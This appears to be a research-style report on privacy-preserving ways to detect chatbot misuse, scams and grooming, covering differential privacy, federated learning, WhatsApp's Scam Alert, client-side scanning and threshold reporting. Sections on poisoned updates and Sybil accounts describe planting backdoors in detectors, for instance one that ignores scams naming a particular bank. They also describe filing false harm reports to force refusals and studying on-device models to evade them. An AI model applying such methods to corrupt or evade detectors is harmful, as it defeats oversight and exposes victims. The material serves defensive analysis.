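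This would suit misuse detection only if misuse looked unusual and ordinary use did not. A fake bank message may closely resemble thousands of real ones that bank employees draft with the same chatbot. But someone with a very rare disease may have conversations unlike anyone else's, and would lose protection because of it. The method also needs a trusted party that can see all the records.

### What a company can do with an aggregate

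An aggregate is enough to justify repairing the model. If a private count shows that the chatbot is writing many fake bank messages, staff can write similar requests, see which ones succeed, and retrain the model or add a filter without knowing who made the original requests.

The company could also use it to warn all its users, or the public, that fraudsters are impersonating a particular bank. If the AI has given dangerous advice, the company could send the same notice to every phone, and each phone would display it only if its owner had received that advice. The company would never learn who saw the notice.

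Investigators can use aggregate statistics to decide where to begin. Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, call outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks", so they publish statistics about outliers without identifying them. One query counts the outliers in a dataset, and another finds the combinations of features that contain the most outliers. A company might learn this way that suspicious requests are concentrated in one language or one version of its app. These counts can need more noise than a simple count of users, because changing one person's record may turn several neighbouring records into outliers.

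Investigators can discover a group this way without being able to name its members. Suppose ten accounts use the same fraudulent script and each phone reports this accurately. A central count at ε = 1 would be about ten, seven standard deviations above zero. The company would know that the script was in use, but the count would fit any other ten accounts almost as well.

Banning an account requires much stronger evidence about one person than differentially private results can provide. At ε = 1, the results can multiply the odds that a given user is a fraudster by at most about 2.7, so odds of one in 100,000 would stay below one in 30,000. A user who appealed against a ban could fairly ask what he was supposed to have written, and the company would be unable to show him.

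A referral to the police needs a suspect and a record of what he did, and the aggregate contains neither. The company would have to get them from another source, such as its own logs, a flag sent from the fraudster's phone, or a message a victim had kept.

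## What happens when participants send false signals or none?

A flag from the fraudster's phone is useful only if the phone sends it, and he owns the phone. A company that relies on users' devices needs them to run its software unchanged and report what they find. Most people have no reason to interfere, but some do, and they can cause four kinds of trouble:

- People can file false harm reports to discredit a company's model, or to make it refuse to discuss a topic they dislike.
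- Participants can send poisoned updates during training, so that the finished detector ignores a particular kind of harm.
- A misuser can switch off or alter the software on his own device.
- A misuser can change harmful content so that a detector he has studied no longer recognises it.

Participants have a much stronger incentive to report browser fingerprinting than fraud. A fraudster controls the one device that could report him. A tracking company can rewrite its script, but it doesn't control the visitor's browser, and the visitor has good reason to let the browser report the script. The company would need to control many browsers to poison FP-Fed's training, a risk that Annamalai and colleagues did not test.

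### How far one liar can move a count

Suppose each phone sends a 1 if its owner received dangerous advice and a 0 otherwise, and a trusted server rejects any other number before it adds the noise for central DP. One liar can then change the total by at most 1, either by adding a false report or by withholding a true one. Nobody can cancel someone else's report, because the server rejects negative numbers.

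Local DP gives a liar more influence. In the coin-flip survey, the company doubles the share of "yes" answers and subtracts a half, so each "yes" counts as 1.5 people and each "no" as −0.5. Honest answers average out correctly because an unaffected user says "yes" a quarter of the time and contributes 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0 on average, while an affected user contributes 1 on average. But someone who ignores the coin and always answers "yes" contributes 1.5 every time.

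The same reasoning works for any ε. In the most accurate version of the survey, a phone tells the truth with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). To correct for the false answers, the company subtracts 1 − p from each answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and divides by 2p − 1. A "yes" therefore counts as

p/(2p − 1) = e^ε/(e^ε − 1),

and a "no" counts as −1/(e^ε − 1).

| ε | A constant "yes" counts as | A constant "no" counts as |
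|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 people | −9.5 people |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 1.01 | −0.01 |

Stronger local privacy gives participants who send false signals more influence. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) explains that privacy requires each message to be almost independent of the user's data, so the company has to magnify small differences between messages, and this magnifies the false messages too.

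In *Prio*, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) give the example of a million phones that each report whether they have a sensitive app, but flip the answer with probability 0.49. They call such a system robust because one phone can change the raw total by at most 1. But after the company corrects for the flips, a phone that always answers "yes" counts as 25.5 people.

Liars can't hide harm to other people in the central count, however many there are, but they can under local DP. At ε = 1, about 172 unaffected people who always answer "no" would cancel the reports of 100 affected people.

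Liars can do more damage if they can alter the software to skip the randomisation. Someone who lies to the survey app but leaves its coin flip unchanged adds only 1 person to the estimate on average, the same as in a central count.

Local noise hides a small number of false reports. With 10 million users and ε = 1, about 5,700 phones would have to always answer "yes" to make a nonexistent harm visible at three standard deviations. In a central count, five would be enough because the noise is much smaller. Five fake accounts look the same as five victims, so a count precise enough to reveal a rare harm can also be faked with a few accounts.

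Cheu, Smith and Ullman proved that no survey design can remove this problem if users send their answers without any back-and-forth. If m of n users send whatever answers they like, they can shift the result of a yes-or-no question by roughly m/(εn), compared with m/n if they lie about their data but otherwise follow the protocol. When users choose among d categories, liars can distort the overall distribution by roughly m√d/(εn). With 10,000 categories and ε = 1, about 1% of users could make the results useless, ignoring constant factors. The researchers also found that protocols that are equally accurate when everyone is honest can differ greatly in how well they resist liars, so a company should not choose one on accuracy alone.

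### False reports about a model or topic

A small group could also put a false accusation on a published list of harms. If 21 Sybil accounts filed the same invented complaint, it would almost certainly pass the publication threshold for ε = 1, while a complaint from five real victims would stay hidden.

Suppose the 21 accounts claim that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a common contraceptive. If the company automatically adds a filter in response, its chatbot stops answering reasonable questions about that contraceptive. A rival company could use the same tactic to make the model look unsafe. Readers of the published list can't tell whether the reporters were real, because the list is designed to hide their identities.

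The company can protect itself by treating a published category as a reason to test the model. Staff can ask about the contraceptive in several ways and read the answers before changing anything. Testing works less well when the harm depends on a long conversation or an older version of the model. The company could also demand proof that its model wrote a quoted answer, though a user may have deliberately provoked a genuine answer.

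False reports do more damage when they become training labels. A reviewer can reject an implausible complaint, but a model trained on every label without checks may classify harmless conversations about contraceptives as dangerous. The company therefore has to check a sample of the reports, which requires some users to let staff read them.

### Does differential privacy resist poisoned updates?

Some attackers want to ruin a model's accuracy. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a wrong answer whenever the input contains a particular feature and leaves its other answers unchanged. For example, a fraud ring might want a scam detector to miss only the scams that name a particular bank. The company could test the detector on thousands of other scams without noticing anything wrong.

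Central DP appears to offer some protection, because it limits how much one participant can change the finished model. Suppose that without an attacker, the detector has a 1% chance of missing messages about this bank. At ε = 1, one attacker can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, ignoring δ. This holds for any update he sends, provided the server rather than his phone enforces the length limit.

The limit weakens quickly as the number of attackers grows, because ε becomes kε for k participants acting together, just as it does for k records from one person. This property is called group privacy. Two attackers could raise the chance of a miss to at most 7.4%, three to 20% and four to 55%. With five, the limit exceeds 100%, so DP no longer restricts how much they could raise the chance of a miss, though they may do much less damage in practice.

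Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) measured the protection in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. In one experiment, 2,400 participants trained a model to recognise handwritten characters. Each round used 24 participants, including one attacker who wanted the model to read any image with one altered pixel as a zero.

| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
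|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Tight limit on update length, no noise | 7% | About 90% |
| Central DP, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central DP, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Local DP, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local DP, ε = 3 | 10% | 62–69% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both forms of DP defend against backdoors better than earlier methods. But clipping updates to the tight length limit, without adding noise, worked almost as well as central DP at ε = 3 and reduced accuracy far less, so clipping may have provided most of the protection in this experiment. The central and local results also can't be compared directly at the same ε, because central DP protects everything a participant contributes, while local DP protects single records.

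Protection was weaker when there were more attackers. In a second experiment, ten of the 100 participants in every round were attackers, and central DP at ε = 3 reduced the backdoor's success from 67% to 20%. In a word-prediction test where 10% of participants were attackers, it reduced success on three planted sentences from 78–87% to 42–50%. When honest participants added local noise but attackers skipped it, the backdoor worked better than it did with no privacy protection.

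DP also cannot distinguish poisoning from a rare harm. If 100 attackers push the model in one direction, their signal is at least as strong as that of 100 victims, so noise that suppresses the attackers will suppress the victims too. The attackers' signal may be stronger, because they can devote their whole update to the backdoor. If dangerous advice accounts for a twentieth of each victim's update, 100 attackers have about 20 times as much influence as 100 victims.

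### When privacy noise hides the attackers

Companies can also screen updates before averaging them. A common method is to compare each update with the others and discard any that look unusual. This works less well when each phone adds noise to its own update, because genuine updates then differ so much that a poisoned one may not stand out.

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences, most of which screen updates in this way. In the main experiments, 30 of 120 participants took part in each round, and six of the 30 were attackers. Across four image and text datasets, a coordinated attack that exploited the noise succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. Attackers who simply added the required noise averaged 57.5%, and those who sent updates without noise averaged 51.9%.

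The coordinated attack's success depended on the share of participants who were attackers. In a test that selected participants at random, it succeeded more than 97% of the time when that share was 20%, and between 81% and 98% of the time at 10%. At 5%, it succeeded less often and its results varied more between defences. For a chatbot with 10 million users, even 5% would mean 500,000 accounts.

Li and colleagues also tried adding more noise at the server. This cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 42%, but accuracy on ordinary images of digits fell from 88% to 11%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

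This finding seems to contradict that of Naseri and colleagues because the two studies tested different things. Naseri and colleagues measured how much DP alone weakens an ordinary backdoor, whereas Li and colleagues gave the server additional filters and the attackers a way to exploit the noise. Noise can weaken a simple attack and still make a more sophisticated one harder to catch.

Neither study establishes how FP-Fed would perform. FP-Fed adds its noise at the server, so updates arrive without noise that could disguise them. Li and colleagues say their attack would have no noise to imitate in such a design.

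Local DP may also leave a company unable to repair the damage. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, attacked three training methods whose servers used averaging rules designed to resist extreme updates. Attackers who adapted to these rules still significantly reduced the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues point out that honest participants may have used up their privacy budgets by the time training fails. The company then can't restart training without revealing more about them than it promised.

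### Checking a number without seeing it

Secure aggregation makes screening harder still, because a server that sees only the sum cannot pick out a suspicious contribution. In a simple version, the server cannot even tell whether a phone sent 1 or 5,000. One phone could make harm look widespread, or send −100 and cancel out 100 real reports. For model updates, *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that encryption makes even a basic limit on an update's length harder to enforce.

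A range proof restores this limit by letting the server check that a hidden number lies within an allowed range without seeing the number. In Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's system, Prio, the phone splits its number between two or more servers run by different organisations. Suppose there are two servers and their arithmetic wraps around at 101, as a clock's does at 12. To report 1, a phone could send 37 to one server and 65 to the other. The shares add up to 102, which wraps around to 1, but either share alone looks random.

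Each server adds up the shares it receives from all phones, and the two totals together give the count. Each phone also sends each server a share of a proof that its number is 0 or 1. The servers exchange a few hundred bytes to check the proof, and they reject the number if the proof fails. One liar can then change the count by at most 1, as in the central count, but no server sees anyone's answer. Prio doesn't add DP noise, but the servers can add it to their totals.

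Range proofs take computing time and require more than one organisation. In a test with five servers around the world, Prio ran 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy, while an older kind of proof ran 267 times slower. Answers stay private as long as at least one server is honest, but the count is reliable only if all of them are. Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the checks require "a significant amount of interaction between the servers" in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, a draft technical specification that includes an updated Prio.

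Model updates need longer proofs because they contain many numbers. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a system that checks the length of hidden updates with only one server. It needs three exchanges between the server and the phones, while an earlier system with similar protection needed 9 to 13 for 1,000 phones, but each participant does more work. On a computer with Apple's M4 chip, the additional proofs took about half a second for an update of roughly 1,000 numbers and seven seconds for one of roughly 16,000.

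FP-Fed's model has about 1,500 weights, so these proofs might be practical for it. Ma and colleagues exclude very large models, such as large language models. They also chose their settings on the assumption that at most 5% of participants are malicious and at most 5% drop out.

None of these proofs can show that a number is true. *DAP* (Geoghegan, 2026), a draft internet standard for collecting private statistics, gives the example of a survey of heights that accepts only values from 80 to 250 cm. The survey would reject a height of 400 cm, but an attacker could still submit many false heights within the range. Similarly, a poisoned update can have a length within the allowed limit.

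### Limiting fake accounts and altered apps

Limiting each report's value to 1 achieves little if one person can send a thousand valid reports. The company could require users to sign in and limit each account to one report a week, but signing in may show the company who is reporting.

Anonymous credentials can enforce the limit without identifying the reporter. The company gives each account one digital token a week and signs it without seeing the token's final form. When someone submits a report with the token, the company can check its own signature but cannot tell which account received the token. The company keeps a list of used tokens so that nobody can use one twice. Geoghegan suggests using a system called Privacy Pass to attach such a token to each report, so that both servers can check it independently.

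Tokens limit reports per account, but one person may have many accounts. An attacker would still need only 21 accounts to get a false category published. The company could make accounts harder to obtain by requiring a phone number or identity document, but this would exclude some honest users and give the company more personal data. Geoghegan notes that an app whose users never log in has no obvious way to authenticate them. The woman who lost her savings to a fake bank message may have no account with the chatbot company either, so she couldn't report it if reports required a token.

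Hiding where reports come from creates a similar conflict. A relay can remove network addresses before forwarding reports, which protects the people who send them. But the company then can't see that a thousand reports came from one computer. Geoghegan proposes having the relay check the senders, so users must trust it not to record who they are.

Device attestation guards against altered software. A secure chip in the phone signs a statement identifying the running program, and the server accepts reports only from the genuine app. Cheu, Smith and Ullman suggest using attestation to make phones randomise their answers correctly. At ε = 1, a liar would then count as one person on average, instead of 1.6. Attestation would also make it harder to simulate thousands of phones on one computer.

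Requiring attestation excludes some people. Older phones may lack the necessary chip, and people who modify their own devices for legitimate reasons would fail the check. Phone makers would also gain the power to decide whose reports count. Attestation verifies only the program, so a genuine app on a genuine phone will still send a false complaint that the phone's owner types in.

### When the misuser's phone stays silent

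A fraudster can hide without forging anything by having his phone send a 0. The range proof is valid because 0 is an allowed answer, and his token is valid because he has a real account. If 80 of 100 fraudsters do this, the company will count about 20, even with little noise and an accurate detector. It can't correct for the missing 80 without knowing what share of fraudsters are hiding. If the count falls next month, there may be less fraud, or more fraudsters may have learned to avoid detection.

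The fraudster could also send nothing. Geoghegan recommends that devices report at regular intervals whatever they have observed, so that the existence of a report doesn't reveal a sensitive event. The company could then notice a missing report if it knew which devices to expect reports from. But phones run out of power, lose their connection and get replaced. If 2% of 10 million phones miss a weekly report, 200,000 will be silent. Even if all 100 fraudsters are among them, only one silent phone in 2,000 belongs to a fraudster.

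A company could require attestation before its chatbot answers any request, so that anyone who switched off the detector would lose access to the service. This would be a much stronger defence, but the company would have to stop serving ordinary web browsers and outside developers' programs, which may not be able to prove what software they run. It also wouldn't stop a fraudster who runs a freely available model on his own computer.

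Even an unaltered detector gives the fraudster an advantage, because the company has to put a copy on his phone. He can see which messages it flags without the company learning that he is testing it. DP doesn't prevent this, because it protects the people in the training data but doesn't hide how the model behaves. Retraining can help, as it did when disguised code defeated ByteDefender, a fingerprinting detector, but the researchers could make as many examples as they needed.

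A company that wants to retrain a fraud detector needs examples of the new wording. At first only a few people will have seen it, so private training and published lists are both likely to miss it. If the fraudsters change their wording after every ten reports, every version may stay below the threshold for publication. Keeping part of the detector on the company's servers would make it harder for fraudsters to study, but the servers would have to examine users' messages.

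Fraudsters have the best examples on their phones but will not share them. People who receive the fraudsters' messages also have the new wording, and they have a reason to let their phones check it.

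## What leaves the phone when scams and grooming are detected on the device?

WhatsApp now offers Scam Alert, an optional feature that runs on the user's phone and checks incoming messages from anyone outside their contacts. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, described the design in August 2026, when it released the feature to a limited group of beta testers. According to *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts* (Pogorelec, 2026), the wider rollout began on 8 December in countries where English is widely spoken, and WhatsApp plans to add more languages in 2027.

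Suppose a stranger messages a woman, claiming to work for her bank. If she has turned on Scam Alert, a small model on her phone compares the wording and course of the conversation with known scam patterns. If they are similar, the app pauses the chat and shows her where the sender is writing from and whether they have any groups in common. The sender doesn't see the warning. She can block or report him, or mark the chat as trusted, which removes the warning and stops Scam Alert from flagging that chat again. A fraudster can therefore turn off detection for the rest of the chat by persuading her to mark it as trusted.

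WhatsApp receives neither the message nor the fact that the model flagged it, unless the user reports it. The phone does automatically send a count of warnings and of how the user responded to them.

### Where the training examples come from

Meta trained Scam Alert's model centrally, rather than with federated learning, on patterns in scam conversations that users had reported. WhatsApp encrypts chats end to end, so only the participants' devices can decrypt them, but someone who reports a chat gives the company a readable copy of some of its messages.

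Harm reports therefore supply the labels here, as the browser's fixed rule did for fingerprinting scripts. Users also supply examples of false alarms. After marking a chat as trusted, a user can choose to send WhatsApp the last five messages she received in it.

Because these users agreed to share their messages, Meta can train on even a few reports of a new scam without adding the noise that hides rare examples in private training. But the model can only learn from scams that somebody recognised.

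### How a warning becomes part of a total

Meta wants to know whether the model works on real messages that nobody reports. It collects the counts for this through a separate system of federated analytics. If the woman's phone showed two warnings on Tuesday and she blocked one of the senders, those numbers travel as follows:

1. The phone stores the counts. At a random time, when it is idle, it asks WhatsApp's server which statistics the company wants. The request passes through another company's relay, which removes the phone's internet address and cannot read the contents. An anonymous credential proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without showing whose.
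2. The phone checks the privacy settings of each statistic, namely ε, δ and the minimum number of contributors, against limits built into the app. If the settings are too weak, it sends nothing.
3. The phone confirms that the receiving TEE runs software listed in a public log. It then encrypts Tuesday's counts and sends them through the relay, with no device identifier and only a rough indication of the time.
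4. One TEE confirms that the phone and the server agree on the privacy settings, and groups the counts with those from other phones. A second TEE adds them to running totals and discards the individual counts.
5. From time to time, the second TEE removes any total with too few contributors, adds noise to the rest and releases them to WhatsApp.

The second step is unusual because the phone enforces a limit of its own. With central DP, users normally have to trust the company to choose a reasonable ε and keep to it. Suppose the app accepted only requests with an ε of at most 1 and a minimum group size of at least 1,000 people. If an engineer requested a count at ε = 5, every phone would refuse. If the request kept to both limits but concerned a test version of the model that only 300 people had, the phones would answer and the TEE would withhold the result.

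Those limits are invented, because Meta's description gives no values for ε, δ or the minimum group size. An app that accepted ε = 10 would also fit the description. Google was more specific about its similar system for finding new keyboard words. Van Overveldt and Ramage give an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week. Meta says the app will let users see its settings and the data their phones have sent.

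The system extends PAPAYA, Meta's earlier platform for federated analytics. In *Federated Analytics in Practice*, Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues (2024) tested PAPAYA on nearly 100 million Android phones. They measured how long the phones waited for network replies and compared the results with the true figures in a central database. About 85% of the data had arrived after 16 hours and more than 96% after four days. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, central noise made almost no visible difference to the distribution of waiting times. Local noise shifted it by about two percentage points, roughly ten times the error of the other methods.

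These results suggest that noise will barely affect a count of warnings across millions of phones. They don't show how much protection a user has over a year. In PAPAYA, Srinivas and colleagues set ε separately for each query and relied on analysts not to repeatedly query the same data. For Scam Alert, Meta says it limits the number and timing of releases to stay within an overall privacy budget, but has not said how large that budget is or how long it lasts.

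Even so, the counts are far less sensitive than messages. Someone who broke into the TEE, which Meta accepts is possible, would find counts of warnings without names or text.

### What the counts miss

Suppose phones show 10,000 warnings in a week. Users block or report the sender after 7,000 of them, mark the chat as trusted after 1,000 and do nothing after the other 2,000. Users therefore judged 12.5% of the 8,000 warnings they acted on to be wrong. If that figure rises to 30% after an update, the new model is probably raising more false alarms.

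A user's choice is weak evidence about any particular message, because a victim may trust a convincing fraudster and people also block honest businesses that annoy them. The action counts can therefore give only a rough estimate of precision, the share of warnings that are correct. Meta says the counts are essential for measuring the false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the model flags, but calculating that rate also requires the number of harmless messages the model checked, which the phones don't send.

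Counts of warnings and user actions don't directly measure recall, the share of scams the model catches, because a missed scam produces no warning and no action. Suppose users receive 10,000 scams in March and the model catches 80%, so phones show 8,000 correct warnings. In April the number falls to 4,000. Scammers may have sent half as many messages, or they may have found new wording that cut the model's recall to 40%. Both would produce the same total, so collecting more of these counts or weakening their privacy protection would not help determine which happened.

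Reports can fill part of this gap. Meta can run the model on scams that users reported and see how many it would have caught. If it catches 900 out of 1,000, its recall is 90% for scams that people recognised, but may be much lower for the ones that fooled them. Warnings can distort this test because they prompt people to report scams that the model already catches. Over time, the scams it misses may make up a smaller share of reports, which would make measured recall higher than actual recall.

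Meta can at least compare two versions of the model fairly. Each phone assigns itself to a test group at random, so the groups should receive similar messages. If one version produces twice as many warnings and users block the sender after the same share of them, it is probably catching more scams. Choosing the group on the phone also prevents Meta from picking which version a particular person gets.

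### Detecting grooming with private training

Central training on reports works for scams partly because people are willing to share a stranger's message about a fake parcel fee. A child may find it much harder to share weeks of conversation with a sexual predator. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether phones could train a detector together while the conversations stayed on each phone.

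The researchers used PANC, a public research dataset of conversations. Its grooming conversations come from Perverted Justice, a website whose adult volunteers posed as children to catch predators. The harmless ones come from public chat rooms and Omegle, a site that paired strangers for conversation. In the simulation, each participant's phone used BERT, an existing language model, to turn a stretch of conversation into 768 numbers, and trained a logistic regression on them.

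Most children never meet a predator, so most phones would hold only harmless examples. The researchers therefore gave every phone a small public set with equal numbers of grooming and harmless conversations. A model trained on this set alone caught 98% of grooming conversations but flagged 24% of harmless ones. After federated training, it caught 85% of grooming conversations and flagged 3% of harmless ones. Training on the participants' own data seems mainly to have helped the model recognize ordinary conversation.

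A useful detector has to warn before the child agrees to meet. The system examines a sliding window of messages and warns when enough of the last ten windows look like grooming. Chehbouni and colleagues scored the system by F-latency, the product of F1 and speed. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Speed is 1 for a warning after the first message and 0.5 for a warning after the median number of messages.

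| Training | Recall | Precision | False alarms | F1 | F-latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central, no noise | 95% | 62% | 7% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Federated, no noise | 85% | 79% | 3% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Federated, server adds noise | 86% | 76% | 3% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Federated, phones add noise during training | 86% | 70% | 4% | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Federated, phones add noise to the text's numbers | 64% | 84% | 2% | 0.73 | 0.52 |

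The third row uses DP-FedAvg, the algorithm behind FP-Fed, with a total ε of 1 and δ of 10⁻⁵ for everything one user contributes. Noise lowered F1 by only 0.01. The typical warning came after about 40% of the median number of messages. The fourth row also has an ε of 1, but this covers a single example within one phone's training, and the total grows each time the server picks the same phone. The last row uses a looser kind of privacy, in which a sexual message may still be recognisable as sexual after the phone has added noise. Chehbouni and colleagues consider protection for the whole user more suitable because a child's entire history needs protecting, although DP-FedAvg requires a trusted server.

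Keeping the conversations on the phones made detection only slightly worse. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that each model flagged 1% of harmless conversations, F1 was 0.85 with central training and 0.83 with federated training, though the federated model was slightly faster. Federated training scores higher in the table mostly because the central model flagged more conversations there, both harmful and harmless. The researchers give no comparison at the 1% rate for the models with noise, but the further loss from DP was probably small too.

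Grooming was also common in this data. The published precision, recall and false-alarm rates imply that it made up about one test conversation in ten. If the real rate were one in 10,000, a million conversations would include 100 cases. The model in the third row would catch 86 of the 100 and raise about 30,000 false alarms, so only one warning in 350 would be correct. Private training would also be harder, as it was for the rare medicine advice.

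The conversations differ from real ones. The volunteers tried to get predators to be explicit and arrange a meeting, and their chats contain little of the open pressure and sexual blackmail that real victims face. The harmless examples come from strangers, some looking for cybersex, rather than from families or school friends. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that such a model could wrongly flag sex workers, LGBTQI+ people or people who date online, and say that police should never use it directly.

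Someone must also label the conversations on real phones. The researchers hope users would provide those labels if they had a way to report predators, so private training would still depend on children or parents recognising the danger.

### Phishing links and scam conversations

Phishing links lead to fake login pages that steal passwords. A detector has to keep up with more than 10,000 new links a day. A record of which links people open reveals much of their browsing. Mozilla.ai's *Federate Phishing Detection* describes a small federated classifier that reads a web address character by character, so it can detect a "1" in place of an "l". It reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 98.4% for a model trained centrally.

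That gap may come mostly from shorter training rather than from keeping the data apart. The federated model trained for three rounds, with one pass over the data in each, while the central model made 20 passes. In other respects the test was easier than real use. It simulated ten participants, each with about 83,000 addresses and a balanced mix of phishing and harmless ones, whereas a real phone would hold far fewer addresses and perhaps no phishing links. The test also added no DP noise, so it measures the performance lost by using federated learning without a formal privacy guarantee.

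Even less evidence supports federated scam detection in conversations. *AI-in-the-Loop* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects scammers and then wastes their time with an AI decoy, but its federated experiments evaluated the decoy's replies, not the detection.

### The objection to scanning on phones

Client-side scanning means checking messages on the user's own device. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argues that it creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone while offering doubtful help against crime. The paper is about systems that search a phone for illegal material and report what they find to the authorities.

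End-to-end encryption stops the messaging company, and anyone who can put pressure on it, from reading a chat. A scanner on the phone reads the message before encryption or after decryption. If it reports matches to someone else, that person learns about the contents even though the encryption still works. The scanner can search for other content just as easily, so a government that had required it for images of child abuse could later add a banned slogan to the list, and users might have no way of noticing. Criminals who know about the scanner can use another app or alter their files.

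Mistakes are also more serious when the result leaves the phone. Chehbouni and colleagues recall a father whom the authorities investigated for child abuse after Google flagged naked pictures of his toddler that he had sent to the child's doctor. If the flag had been visible only to the father, he could have ignored it.

The EU has been arguing about this since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that included scanning encrypted messages. Critics call it Chat Control. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content by late November 2026. A temporary law allows companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028, and the negotiators were trying to agree on permanent rules.

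The negotiators still disagreed about how far voluntary scanning should go, particularly whether to cover grooming and previously unknown images as well as known ones. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wanted to limit scanning to specific targets with a judge's approval, which the Commission and the member states' governments opposed. Breyer, who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, but important points were still unsettled six days earlier, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

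### How far WhatsApp's safeguards answer it

Scam Alert differs from the systems that Abelson and colleagues criticised because only the user sees its warnings. She chooses to turn it on, and it checks messages that strangers send her. Even if Meta secretly trained the model to recognise a protest slogan, Meta would learn only roughly how many warnings the slogan had caused, not who had received the slogan. To identify those people, Meta would have to change the app as well as the model.

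Meta has also made it harder to change the model secretly. It publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that researchers can test it. Before any version, even an experimental one, reaches a phone, its digital fingerprint goes into a public log whose entries nobody can alter or delete. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs each entry with a key that Meta doesn't hold. The phone checks the signature, the log and the downloaded files, and doesn't load the model if anything fails to match. It also requests the model anonymously, so the server can't pick out one person's phone.

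These measures protect well against Meta sending a special model to a journalist or an activist. Meta would have to put that model in a log that anyone can read, and would have no reliable way to deliver it to the right phone. The measures depend on several companies not working together against users. In an earlier WhatsApp system assessed by the security firm NCC Group (2025), Cloudflare kept the logs and Fastly ran the relay.

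People may not understand a model even after it is published. Researchers can run millions of messages through it and still miss a rare phrase that triggers a warning, just as a company might never notice that a poisoned scam detector ignored one bank. The log proves that everyone has the same model, but outsiders have to find out what that model detects. Users can switch on a record of which messages the model flagged, which would help if enough people checked and compared their records.

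Meta also writes the app that carries out all these checks, so it could remove them in an update. Researchers could detect this by examining the new version, but someone would have to do so for every update. Starks (2026) reports in *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning* that Meta worked with outside researchers during the beta and plans a dedicated programme to reward people who find flaws.

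Meta's decision to publish the weights makes the model easier to check but also easier to fool. A scammer could already test messages on his own phone, but with the weights he can do so faster and automatically. He can also avoid the model by taking over the account of one of the victim's contacts, because Scam Alert doesn't check messages from contacts.

Meta designed Scam Alert to be optional and not to report matches, but a government could still order the company to make it compulsory, add other targets and report what it detects. The public log might expose such an order but could not prevent it. Meta could no longer object that phones are too slow to classify messages, since it has shown that they are fast enough for a mass-market app. Whether a government may give such an order depends on legislation, and the EU's exclusion of encrypted messages was still provisional when the December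 talks began.

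## Can reports stay sealed until enough people make the same one?

Meta can learn from WhatsApp's private counts how many scam warnings users saw, but not what any of the scams said. An AI company that relies on such counts may likewise learn that about 100 people reported dangerous advice about medicines, but its staff have to read the chatbot's answers to fix the model.

Some users will just send the conversation, but others would do so only if they knew that other people had the same complaint. A threshold system is meant for the second group. Each person files a full report immediately, but nobody can read it until a set number of people have filed a matching one.

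### How ten reports open and nine stay closed

The underlying technique is secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares. A set number of shares, called the threshold, reveals the secret, and any smaller number reveals nothing. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) uses a line to explain the version with a threshold of two.

Suppose the secret is 7, the height at which the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis. One person gets the point (2, 13) and another gets (5, 22). Lines through the first point can cross the axis at any height, so nobody can learn anything about the secret from that point alone. With both points, anyone can calculate that the line rises by 9 as x increases by 3, so its slope is 3. Moving back from x = 2 to x = 0 therefore lowers the height by 6, from 13 to 7.

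A threshold of ten needs a curve with ten unknown numbers:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₉x⁹,

where s is the secret. Ten points determine all ten numbers, including s. With nine points, every possible value of s still fits exactly one curve. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, which keeps all of those values equally likely.

Now let s be the key that encrypts a set of matching reports. Each reporter sends an encrypted report and one point on the curve. After nine reports, the company still can't calculate the key, so it can't read any of them. The tenth report supplies the last point the company needs to calculate the key and read all ten.

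This works only if ten people who have never met use the same curve.

### STAR: the report determines the curve

Davidson, Genereux and colleagues (2021), in *STAR*, solved this problem by deriving the curve from the report itself. Several of them worked at Brave, a browser company, and they wanted software developers to be able to collect usage data without seeing anything unique to one person. Applied to harm reports, each report would carry a short label, such as a model version and the names of two medicines, and the system would work as follows:

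1. The phone disguises the label and sends it to a randomness server, which combines it with a secret key and returns the result. The phone removes the disguise and is left with a long, random-looking number. The same label always produces the same number, but the server never sees the label.
2. The phone cuts the number into three parts. The first is the secret, from which the phone derives an encryption key. The second fixes the rest of the curve, and the third is a tag.
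3. The phone encrypts the label together with the user's own account of what happened. It sends this to a second server, along with the tag and a random point on the curve.
4. The second server groups reports by tag. When a group reaches the threshold, the server calculates the key and decrypts every report in it.

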